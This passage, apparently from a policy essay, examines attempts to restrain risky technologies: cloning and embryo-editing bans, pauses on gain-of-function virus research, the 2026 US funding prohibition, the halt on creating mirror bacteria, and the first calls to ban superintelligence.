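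The guidelines remained in force after the fears that prompted them had faded. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them with a policy on all biohazards that would also remove paperwork for low-risk work. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the new policy would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, but it would still be a condition of NIH funding. For half a century, the guidelines have not bound companies that take no federal money.

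### Human cloning

In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning the following month, and in 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty that prohibits it. Many countries passed laws against human cloning, though the United States did not. The House of Representatives voted for a ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not pass one because senators could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well as cloning babies.

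The same disagreement prevented a global treaty. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations convention against cloning babies. Nearly every government supported such a ban, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also cover cloning embryos for research, and countries that permitted such research, including Britain, refused. In March 2005, the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

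No one has shown that a cloned child exists, though a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced one in 2002. The national bans are only a modest part of the reason. Cloning is inefficient and dangerous for the offspring. When Chinese scientists cloned macaques by a similar method in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two live babies. Few people want a cloned child enough to accept such odds, and no country would gain an advantage over another by producing one, so cloning has been close to a harmony game for most governments.

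### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of an embryo is more tempting. It might let parents avoid passing on a disease, although most couples can already do this by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Some people also hope to use editing to improve healthy children. Later generations inherit the changes, so they could also inherit a mistake.

Baylis and colleagues, in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The policies range from criminal statutes to guidelines with no penalty.

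China had only rules of the weaker kind when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, though fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep a father from passing on the virus. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

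The ban therefore failed to prevent the first edited babies, but it may have prevented others. In 2019, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he has not announced a birth. The lack of further known cases is only moderate evidence of compliance. The world heard about He Jiankui's experiment because he wanted fame, but a private clinic with a wealthy client would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

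The United States indirectly bans clinical trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such trials are illegal without permission from the Food and Drug Administration, and since 2015 Congress has repeatedly forbidden the agency to spend money on considering them. Because this restriction must be renewed with the budget, it is easier to drop than a permanent statute.

The patchwork of national rules came under more pressure in 2025. In May, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. A few months later, an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe. It said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had evidence of safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. As the technique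 improves, the benefit of going ahead grows, and one permissive country may be enough to serve clients from all the others.

### Two pauses on making viruses more dangerous

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. An American advisory board first asked the journals to withhold the methods. It changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

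In January of that year, 39 flu researchers had promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year so governments could work out rules. The pause faced little opposition, because the people whose work it stopped had proposed it. Nobody appears to have broken it. But it covered only new experiments, and the two papers that had caused the alarm came out during the pause.

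The government imposed the second pause after several accidents at federal laboratories. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax, and NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

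The pause stopped 21 projects. NIH later exempted 10, five on flu and five on MERS, so 11 remained halted when the pause ended in December 2017. A review panel in the health department then took over and examined only three projects in its first few years. Critics complained that NIH staff decided which projects the panel would see.

Compliance depended on which experiments the pause covered. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, used an NIH grant to support coronavirus research in Wuhan. In 2016, NIH staff decided that the planned experiments fell outside the pause, provided that the group stopped work and notified NIH if any modified virus grew much better than its parent. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that a modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this, and NIH said that the viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus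 to have caused the pandemic. In January 2025, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The dispute shows that a funding condition is harder to enforce when the laboratory is abroad and the funder relies on the grant holder's own reports.

A stricter 2024 policy, which NIH told its grant holders would merge and replace the earlier review rules, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explained how the agency would carry out the order. According to the terms quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end its support for such work in countries of concern and wherever foreign oversight was inadequate, and suspend it everywhere else. Unfunded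 collaborations also had to stop. The replacement policy appeared more than ten months late.

### The American policy of July 2026

NIH's *Announcement* (2026), published on 28 July, calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy prohibits federal support for this research. Under the United States Government's definition, an experiment is forbidden only if it meets two conditions.

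The first is that the experiment seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms);
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
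- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The second condition is that the work could have significant negative consequences for society, such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or serious losses in agriculture. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any agent.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
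| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if an independent federal body finds that it falls outside the prohibited category |
| Any life science in a country of concern, or abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed if the funder judges local oversight as good as American oversight |
| Purely computational work | Allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

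Scientists applying for funding must state in writing whether their project could fall into either gain-of-function category. If it could, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits and make a plan for changing the experiment. The plan is meant to keep the project out of the prohibited category, so scientists can't use it to get permission for a forbidden experiment. The federal review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work.

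The boundary between the categories is hard to draw. Research has "potential" if experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it is forbidden if the risk is "substantial", which the policy does not define. A footnote also tells reviewers to weigh the possible contribution to medicines and vaccines, so what looks like a flat prohibition includes a judgement about benefits. The Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse researchers.

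Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomes the flexibility because no list could anticipate everything biologists will try. He expects the policy to rule out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. In response to the microbiologists' complaint about broad definitions, he points out that an American expert report proposed seven similar categories in 2004. But the report recommended reviewing experiments in those categories, and a definition good enough to trigger a discussion may be too loose for a ban.

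A scientist who discovers that a project may have become forbidden must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and all federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may treat a scientist's violation as the institution's. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, researchers also risk liability under the False Claims Act because the policy makes compliance a condition of payment. The act lets the government recover three times its losses and gives a share to private citizens who expose the fraud. A laboratory technician could therefore profit from reporting a false statement. Such reports may catch more violations than audits by the federal review body, which can audit a quarter of the projects that scientists declare harmless.

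In principle, these penalties are large enough to deter almost anyone. Suppose a forbidden project would bring a university $2.5 million, and a five-year exclusion would cost it $1.5 billion. The university would lose money on average by cheating if its chance of being caught and excluded were above about one in 600. But officials might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a major university, and the penalty would deter less if universities didn't expect the government to impose it.

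The largest gap is privately funded research. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must report dangerous work that it does with other money, but it may continue that work. The United States Government only encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt similar controls, and warns that refusing could count against them if they later apply for funding. It acknowledges in its policy that closing the gap would require a statute. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent body that would review risky projects before any agency funds them, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*, but that review would still cover only federal grants.

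Funding agencies were supposed to issue detailed guidance within 120 days, by 17 November 2026, although another passage of the policy allows them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that projects already suspended would stay suspended until the guidance and the review body were in place. They were still suspended in September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. It is unclear whether the agencies met the November date. A newsletter published by the law firm Jones Day (2026) on 17 November describes the policy without mentioning any guidance, but a short summary of several months' news could easily have left it out. Any delay matters to scientists whose projects might pass review, because those projects are suspended along with the rest.

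### Is the research worth the risk?

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments say the work answered an important question. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and the experiments showed that it could. The results also gave health officials a list of genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. Other disputed research has had more direct uses. Researchers adapted coronaviruses to infect mice so that they could test treatments, which is why NIH exempted some MERS projects from the 2014 pause. Researchers also tested remdesivir in such mice before it became a drug for COVID-19.

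Opponents reply that the warning list is less useful than it sounds, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains and officials rarely sample enough animals to notice a dangerous virus before it spreads. They add that safer methods can answer many of the same questions. Scientists can study fragments that cannot reproduce, or weaken a virus to learn which parts it needs. However, these methods may not show whether a complete virus would spread between animals, which is what the ferret experiments were meant to test.

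The best-known risk estimate comes from Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-security laboratories had reported four infections among workers in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak. They put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that a laboratory worked with a highly transmissible and deadly flu virus. Given the number of people such a pandemic might kill, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

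Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory was far safer than average, with vaccinated staff, sealed cabinets and plans for isolating anyone infected. He calculated that the lab would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Four infections are a small sample, and they came from laboratories that worked with other germs under other rules. Fouchier's calculation assumes that several safeguards fail independently, but one careless or dishonest worker could defeat many of them at once. In a 2016 report of more than 1,000 pages, Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that NIH hired to study the question, noted a lack of data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It also found that most of the added danger came from a small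 subset of experiments, which favours a narrow rule over a broad one.

One pandemic, the 1977 flu, probably had a human origin. The strain closely resembled viruses from the 1950s, and Wain-Hobson suggests that it came from a poorly weakened vaccine. If he is right, scientific work can cause a pandemic, but this case provides little evidence about how much risk gain-of-function experiments add. COVID-19 doesn't settle that question either, because its origin is still disputed.

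### What can one country's funding ban show?

The choice of risk estimate determines which game the United States is in. About 4 per cent of the world's people are American, so on the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, a year of research in one laboratory would kill about 84 Americans on average. At $7 million a life, the value Shulman and Thornley used, this is a loss of roughly $590 million a year, far more than such a laboratory costs to run. Unless the research had enormous benefits, the country would do better to stop it whatever other countries did, which makes this a harmony game. On Fouchier's estimate, the expected loss would be only about $12,000 a year, even if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people. Almost any benefit would then justify the work, and there would be no lose-lose problem.

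The policy of 2026 therefore shows that a government that believes the higher estimates may act on them, despite protests from the scientists whose funding it controls. It is not evidence that states can restrain themselves when restraint would help a rival, because few people in Washington think that China would gain a decisive advantage by altering flu viruses. The policy also leaves the country exposed to accidents abroad and to anything foreign scientists publish. The United States Government encourages other countries to stop too, but offers them nothing in return and threatens to withdraw only its own grants.

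The policy has passed the first of the three tests. It is too early to judge compliance, because the system for detecting violations was still being built in autumn 2026. The policy's effect will depend heavily on whether anyone else will pay for the work. After President Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004, because patients and investors expected cures. There is no comparable demand for dangerous flu experiments, so fewer of them are likely to find private money. Foreign governments are more plausible funders, and an American scientist who cannot do an experiment at home may have a former student abroad who can.

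### A test ban for pandemics

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants a ban that would bind other countries too. He proposed the pandemic test-ban treaty in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the 2022 Geneva Paper mentioned earlier. He argues that many people can already assemble a virus from its published sequence but don't know which sequences would cause a pandemic. Scientists can find out with a small set of laboratory tests. If they identify such a virus and publish the result to warn the world, everyone with those skills will know which virus to assemble.

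If a thousand people could follow the recipe, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance of an attack would be about 1 per cent a year. None of them would need to know how to design a weapon, because well-meaning scientists would already have done the design work.

Esvelt would ban the tests themselves. He compares them to nuclear test explosions, because nobody can rely on an untested weapon. He also thinks nuclear powers have a selfish reason to agree, since a known pandemic virus would let small groups kill as many people as a nuclear arsenal could. The ban is meant to allow time for better defences, such as monitoring wastewater for new viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light.

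Some virologists object that the tests help them decide which animal viruses deserve a vaccine. Esvelt answers that nobody can show that a vaccine works against a disease no person has caught, so early identification would save little time. This seems right about final approval, but researchers could finish the design and the first safety trials in advance, and in a fast pandemic gaining even a few weeks would save many lives. Because the tests have some benefit, his case requires a higher probability of misuse than it would if they had none, and no good data exist on how many people would attempt it.

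Verification is a more serious problem, because these tests take place indoors with equipment that many virology laboratories own. A treaty could still stop scientists from publishing the results, and publication is what worries Esvelt most. But like the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty could not rule out a secret military programme.

Software may also weaken a test ban. If programs become able to predict from a sequence alone how well a virus would spread, attackers will have less need for laboratory tests. The American policy prohibits dangerous experiments but allows purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern. Some of the knowledge an attacker could use is already public. Scientists published the full sequence of the 1918 flu virus in 2005, though many people now have some immunity to its descendants. A treaty could still limit how much more is published.

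One agency's decision to close a research programme came closer to Esvelt's aim than any negotiation has. In 2021, the American aid agency USAID launched a $125 million programme to collect unknown viruses from animals and study which of them might threaten people. Esvelt and others warned that it could give terrorists a list of viruses to use as weapons. USAID closed the programme early, in 2023, with little public attention.

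### Restraint that nobody counts

Decisions like USAID's rarely appear in histories of technology, because they produce no technology to describe. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, has tried to collect cases of what it calls resisted technological temptations, technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but held back from. Its case studies include nuclear power, deliberate cooling of the climate and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Katja Grace, who founded the group, gives further examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including the American regulator's ban on human trials of strep A vaccines. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about half a million people a year.

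These cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable, but they are poor evidence of how often restraint works, because they were chosen from technologies that people did hold back. It is also hard to tell whether people gave up a technology out of restraint or because it was a bad investment. Nuclear power slowed partly because the public feared it and partly because the plants were expensive, and public fear also led to regulation that raised their cost.

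Failed attempts at restraint are just as easy to overlook. In the early 1970s, prominent scientists and theologians called for a halt to fertilising human eggs outside the body. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, but they found private money, and the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. The United States government never paid for such research on any scale, so American clinics developed the technique with their patients' fees. In vitro fertilisation has since led to millions of births, and hardly anyone lists it as a failed ban. In 1999, the Council of Europe's assembly called for a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people. When American surgeons gave a man a pig's heart in 2022, few reports mentioned the proposed moratorium.

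Suppose, for example, that scientists or officials have called for restraint on 40 technologies and succeeded with ten. If later writers remember eight of the successes but only six of the failures, they will put the success rate at 57 per cent instead of 25. Writers can also underestimate how often restraint succeeds, because a technology that someone quietly abandoned leaves even less trace than a failed campaign.

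Asilomar is probably the most remembered case, partly because researchers gave up so little. A better sample, chosen before anyone checked what happened next, would begin with every public call to halt a line of research in some period, including calls that turned out to be mistaken, such as those against in vitro fertilisation. A ban on IVF that everyone obeyed would have passed the first two tests, but it would have prevented millions of wanted births without averting any known catastrophe.

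## The attempt to prohibit mirror life

Nobody has made a mirror organism, and many of the scientists best able to try now say that nobody should. When they called for a prohibition, no mirror-life products or weapons existed, and only a few laboratories had a long-term aim of making mirror cells.

### Why handedness matters

Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Molecules in living things work by fitting together, so the wrong form often has no effect. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but cannot metabolise it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating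 it*.

In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Someone would have to build such an organism, because it could not evolve from existing life. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse every molecule at once.

The best-known account of the danger is *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article based on a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells examine, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually kills them. If it failed to respond to a mirror bacterium, the bacterium could multiply until it killed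 its host. The same weakness might exist in people, animals and plants, so one organism could infect a very wide range of species.

Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to feed because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these to support growth. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror-image antibiotics, but treating the world's soils, forests and wild animals would be impossible.

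### The warning and the halt

Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* noted that the article had 38 authors, including Nobel Prize winners. Among them were the geneticists George Church and Craig Venter, several scientists working in China, and Kevin Esvelt and Thomas Inglesby, who had both already warned about risky virus research. Most of the 38 said they had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major threat.

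They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be prohibited, and that funders refuse to pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was much smaller than it looked. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA. They proposed no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, or on most work with synthetic cells of the usual handedness. They thought that engineering mirror bacteria to survive only in a laboratory would not make them safe enough, because somebody could later undo the engineering.

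*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) traces concern about mirror life to a warning published in *Science* in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build synthetic mirror cells and "safely deploy" them, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work. Part of the attraction was intellectual. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published by *Issues in Science and Technology*, a contributor who had worked on mirror cells describes them as a big puzzle that needed researchers from several fields.

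Kate Adamala, the article's lead author, was one of the four scientists who led the American project, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. She stopped her research on mirror cells when she realised what they might do, according to illuminem's summary of a CNN story. Other projects also shrank or ended. By early 2026, Adamala and her co-authors believed that nobody was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), says that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell. Those laboratories may since have dropped the goal, but nobody inspects them to find out.

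### What binds and what is only declared

Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester in 2025, and at the National University of Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with several of the article's authors, helped convene these meetings. At a 2025 conference named after Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

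On 9 March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, a brief that describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The brief calls for international action, such as a global forum, to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

Most of these measures bind nobody.

| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds |
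|---|---|---|
| Science article and 2025 conference statement | Ask scientists not to create mirror life | Nobody |
| UNESCO committee | Recommends a global moratorium | Nobody |
| UN scientific advisers | Ask for a forum and red lines | Nobody |
| UKRI, Britain's public research funder | Lists mirror biology as research with potential for misuse | Nobody, as far as creating mirror life is concerned |
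| Several American research funders | Refuse to pay for creating mirror life | Scientists who want their money |
| US policy of July 2026 | Prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms | Federally funded researchers |

Mint's columnist writes that a moratorium has held so far, but no government or major scientific body had declared one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that none had. He considered a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life "completely uncontroversial". The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents of any origin, so it probably already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but it permits peaceful research.

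The American rule on mirror organisms is a single footnote to the policy on gain-of-function research. The first outcome on the policy's list is making a biological agent more harmful, and the footnote adds, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Wain-Hobson calls the footnote excellent, but the policy does not define a mirror organism, so it is unclear whether a cell with only some reversed molecules would count. The policy prohibits research only if it could also seriously harm society, and a scientist who thought the fears exaggerated might argue that a particular mirror cell could not. The footnote doesn't mention mirror genomes, which Adamala and colleagues also want to prevent. Privately funded work remains legal.

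Three days after the policy appeared, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that governments had not yet set out policy responses. This was nearly correct, since the policy addresses mirror life only in a very short footnote.

More detailed rules may follow. The Mirror Life Policy Working Group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is drafting recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four leaders include Chenli Liu, who heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the president of the European Research Council. RAND published another paper, a guide for policymakers, in November 2026.

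These efforts are less independent of one another than they look. Liu and another of the Carnegie group's leaders signed the Science article, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides the group's staff support. Matthew Nicotra, another signatory, co-wrote all three RAND papers. Several of the endorsements therefore come partly from people who issued the warning, though that does not make the warning wrong.

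### Who would gain from a mirror bacterium?

For mirror life, both the benefit of the research (b in the worked example) and the loss from falling behind (d) appear to be close to zero. A mirror bacterium might be useful for manufacturing mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make these in other ways. A state that used a mirror bacterium as a weapon would endanger its own people and crops, and making one would not protect a state against a rival's.

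If this is right, mirror life is close to a pure lose-lose case, because anyone who made it would suffer along with everyone else. States that understood this would be in a harmony game, in which each would hold back whatever its rivals did. This would make sense of Kalra and colleagues' advice, which would be reckless in many arms races. They want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They also recommend working with China from the start and avoiding any statement that might turn mirror life into a contest. Suspicion could give armed forces an interest in mirror life that they do not have now.

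The remaining danger comes from people who see the payoffs differently. Kalra and colleagues think someone might go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they could control the organism, perhaps even as a weapon. NTI's *Risky Business* also finds no practical benefit in mirror life, but warns that a sophisticated group might try to create mirror agents that existing medicines could not stop.

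The number of capable laboratories therefore matters more than rivalry between states. If each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 23 per cent with five laboratories and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. Mirror-cell research is still a minor subfield, according to the 2024 essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*. But the UN's advisers expect continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, which would let more people try.

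In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. RAND's November guide, *A Policymaker’s Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of 10 to 30 years. In related work, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 a synthetic cell of the usual handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium.

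### Which condition did the work?

Mint's columnist attributes the halt to five conditions: researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the field was small enough to coordinate, no state had staked its competitive position on success, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own projects. He suggests that if any one had been missing, some scientists might still be working towards mirror life.

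One case cannot show that all five conditions were necessary, but comparing 2019 with 2024 helps show which ones mattered. In 2019 the field was already small, with no commercial backing and no great power depending on it, yet public funders on three continents paid for the work. The main change by 2024 was that leading researchers now believed an escaped mirror organism would be uncontrollable. That belief is also the most likely reason the pioneers gave up their projects, so the first condition probably led to the fifth.

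The earlier halts in biology support this reading. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 were also few and had little private money at stake, but they thought their experiments were worth doing and meant to resume them. The biologists at Asilomar ended their halt after seven months because they thought precautions could contain the risk. Adamala and colleagues reject even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, so they have no similar reason to start again.

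The other conditions made it easy to act on that belief. It also helped that the researchers had other work to do, a condition Mint leaves out. They could use many of the same skills on synthetic cells of the usual handedness, and the Science article says most of that research should continue. Adamala works at the University of Minnesota, where the new synthetic cell was made. DuPont also had an alternative, in its substitutes for CFCs, although it developed them only after regulation was threatened.

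### Inferred harm and useful molecules

Nobody has observed the harm that a ban would prevent. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says much of the subject remains speculative because nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. The Straits Times article, whose authors helped host the Singapore meeting and favour safeguards, concedes that some of the worst predictions cannot be confirmed without making a mirror organism.

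Scientists can still test parts of the argument safely. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. The evidence on immune systems is less certain. Some critics point out that glycans, sugar-based molecules that help the body tell its own cells from foreign ones, vary in handedness between species. Fady wants researchers to test next whether immune systems would detect mirror bacteria, which they could do without making any. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warns that filling gaps in knowledge indiscriminately could make mirror life easier to create.

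A ban on the organism itself can be justified without certainty about the danger, because the ban would sacrifice so little. Suppose a mirror bacterium would be worth $10 billion to the United States, and an escape would kill 3.3 million Americans, about 1 per cent of the population. At $7 million a life, the deaths would cost about $23 trillion. Making the bacterium would then be worthwhile only if the chance of such an escape were below about one in 2,300, and nobody has evidence that it is.

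This reasoning is weaker for the steps that lead towards a mirror organism, because some of them are valuable. Dialysis patients take etelcalcetide, a drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. The body breaks these molecules down slowly, so the drugs can last longer.

Almost everyone wants to allow mirror molecules and prevent mirror organisms. They disagree about the steps in between, such as making a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture without any living cell, but it would also bring mirror life closer. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation, prefers clear, narrow red lines to sweeping global rules,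 according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A RAND scientist writing in *Issues in Science and Technology* accepts that drawing the line earlier might rule out useful applications, but thinks this may be necessary.

Where the line is drawn also affects enforcement. If a ban covers only the finished organism, a violator breaks it only by succeeding, and by then it may be too late to respond. An earlier line would give others time to notice but would hinder medicine more. If there is no agreed line, each laboratory can convince itself that its next step is harmless, much as players in the threshold experiments held back money when they did not know how much was enough.

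Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA may be the most practical thing to monitor. Known life does not use them, so a laboratory has to buy or make them. But monitoring will become harder if mirror drugs succeed, because many more buyers will have legitimate reasons to order these building blocks.

### Acting before interests form

A ban on mirror life would be cheap at present because hardly anyone would need compensation. It would not deprive any company of a product or any city of a major employer. The American mirror-cell grant totalled $4 million, whereas the programme that helped persuade the nuclear laboratories to accept a test ban was expected to cost about $4.5 billion a year.

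That could change as the market for mirror molecules grows. Decades ago, somebody patented left-handed glucose as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to produce and never went on sale. A firm that sold such products would want to make them more cheaply, and a mirror bacterium that produced them as it grew might seem ideal. A prohibition adopted now would discourage investors from counting on such a bacterium and encourage them to develop methods that do not need living cells.

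Acting early means acting on weak evidence. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. A technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to control, and by the time they are obvious, too much depends on it. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many people in the discussions about mirror life feel it is too early for rules. She asks what they would take as a sign that the time had come. In their July strategy, Kalra and colleagues say there are few reliable early warnings, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible.

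The halt shows that scientists will give up an ambitious goal when they come to believe it is dangerous and have other work to do. It met little opposition because people who had pursued the goal led the call to stop. Nobody has yet had to comply when a mirror bacterium was close to being made. It is also unclear how much the halt has changed, since nobody expected a mirror bacterium by 2026 even if the work had continued.

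Some of the scientists who signed the 2024 article wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined wrongdoer once the technology was feasible. RAND estimates that this may not happen until the 2050s. Many of the signatories will have retired by then, and only a statute or a treaty could bind their successors.

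## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Mirror life has almost no commercial backers, whereas some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. Banning superintelligence would require overcoming their opposition and getting rival states to trust each other.

The best-known call to ban superintelligence is a statement published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want development prohibited until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Five Nobel laureates have also signed, according to the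 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The halt would be a moratorium because it would end once both conditions were met, and it would be binding if governments made it law. The conditions would be hard to meet. Scientists disagree sharply about the danger, so a determined minority could prevent a consensus for years. Even if every expert thought a superintelligence safe, the public could still refuse it. The scientists who want to prohibit mirror life would require only evidence that it is less dangerous than it appears before lifting the prohibition. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition was met, or what companies would have to stop doing in the meantime.

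### What a treaty might forbid

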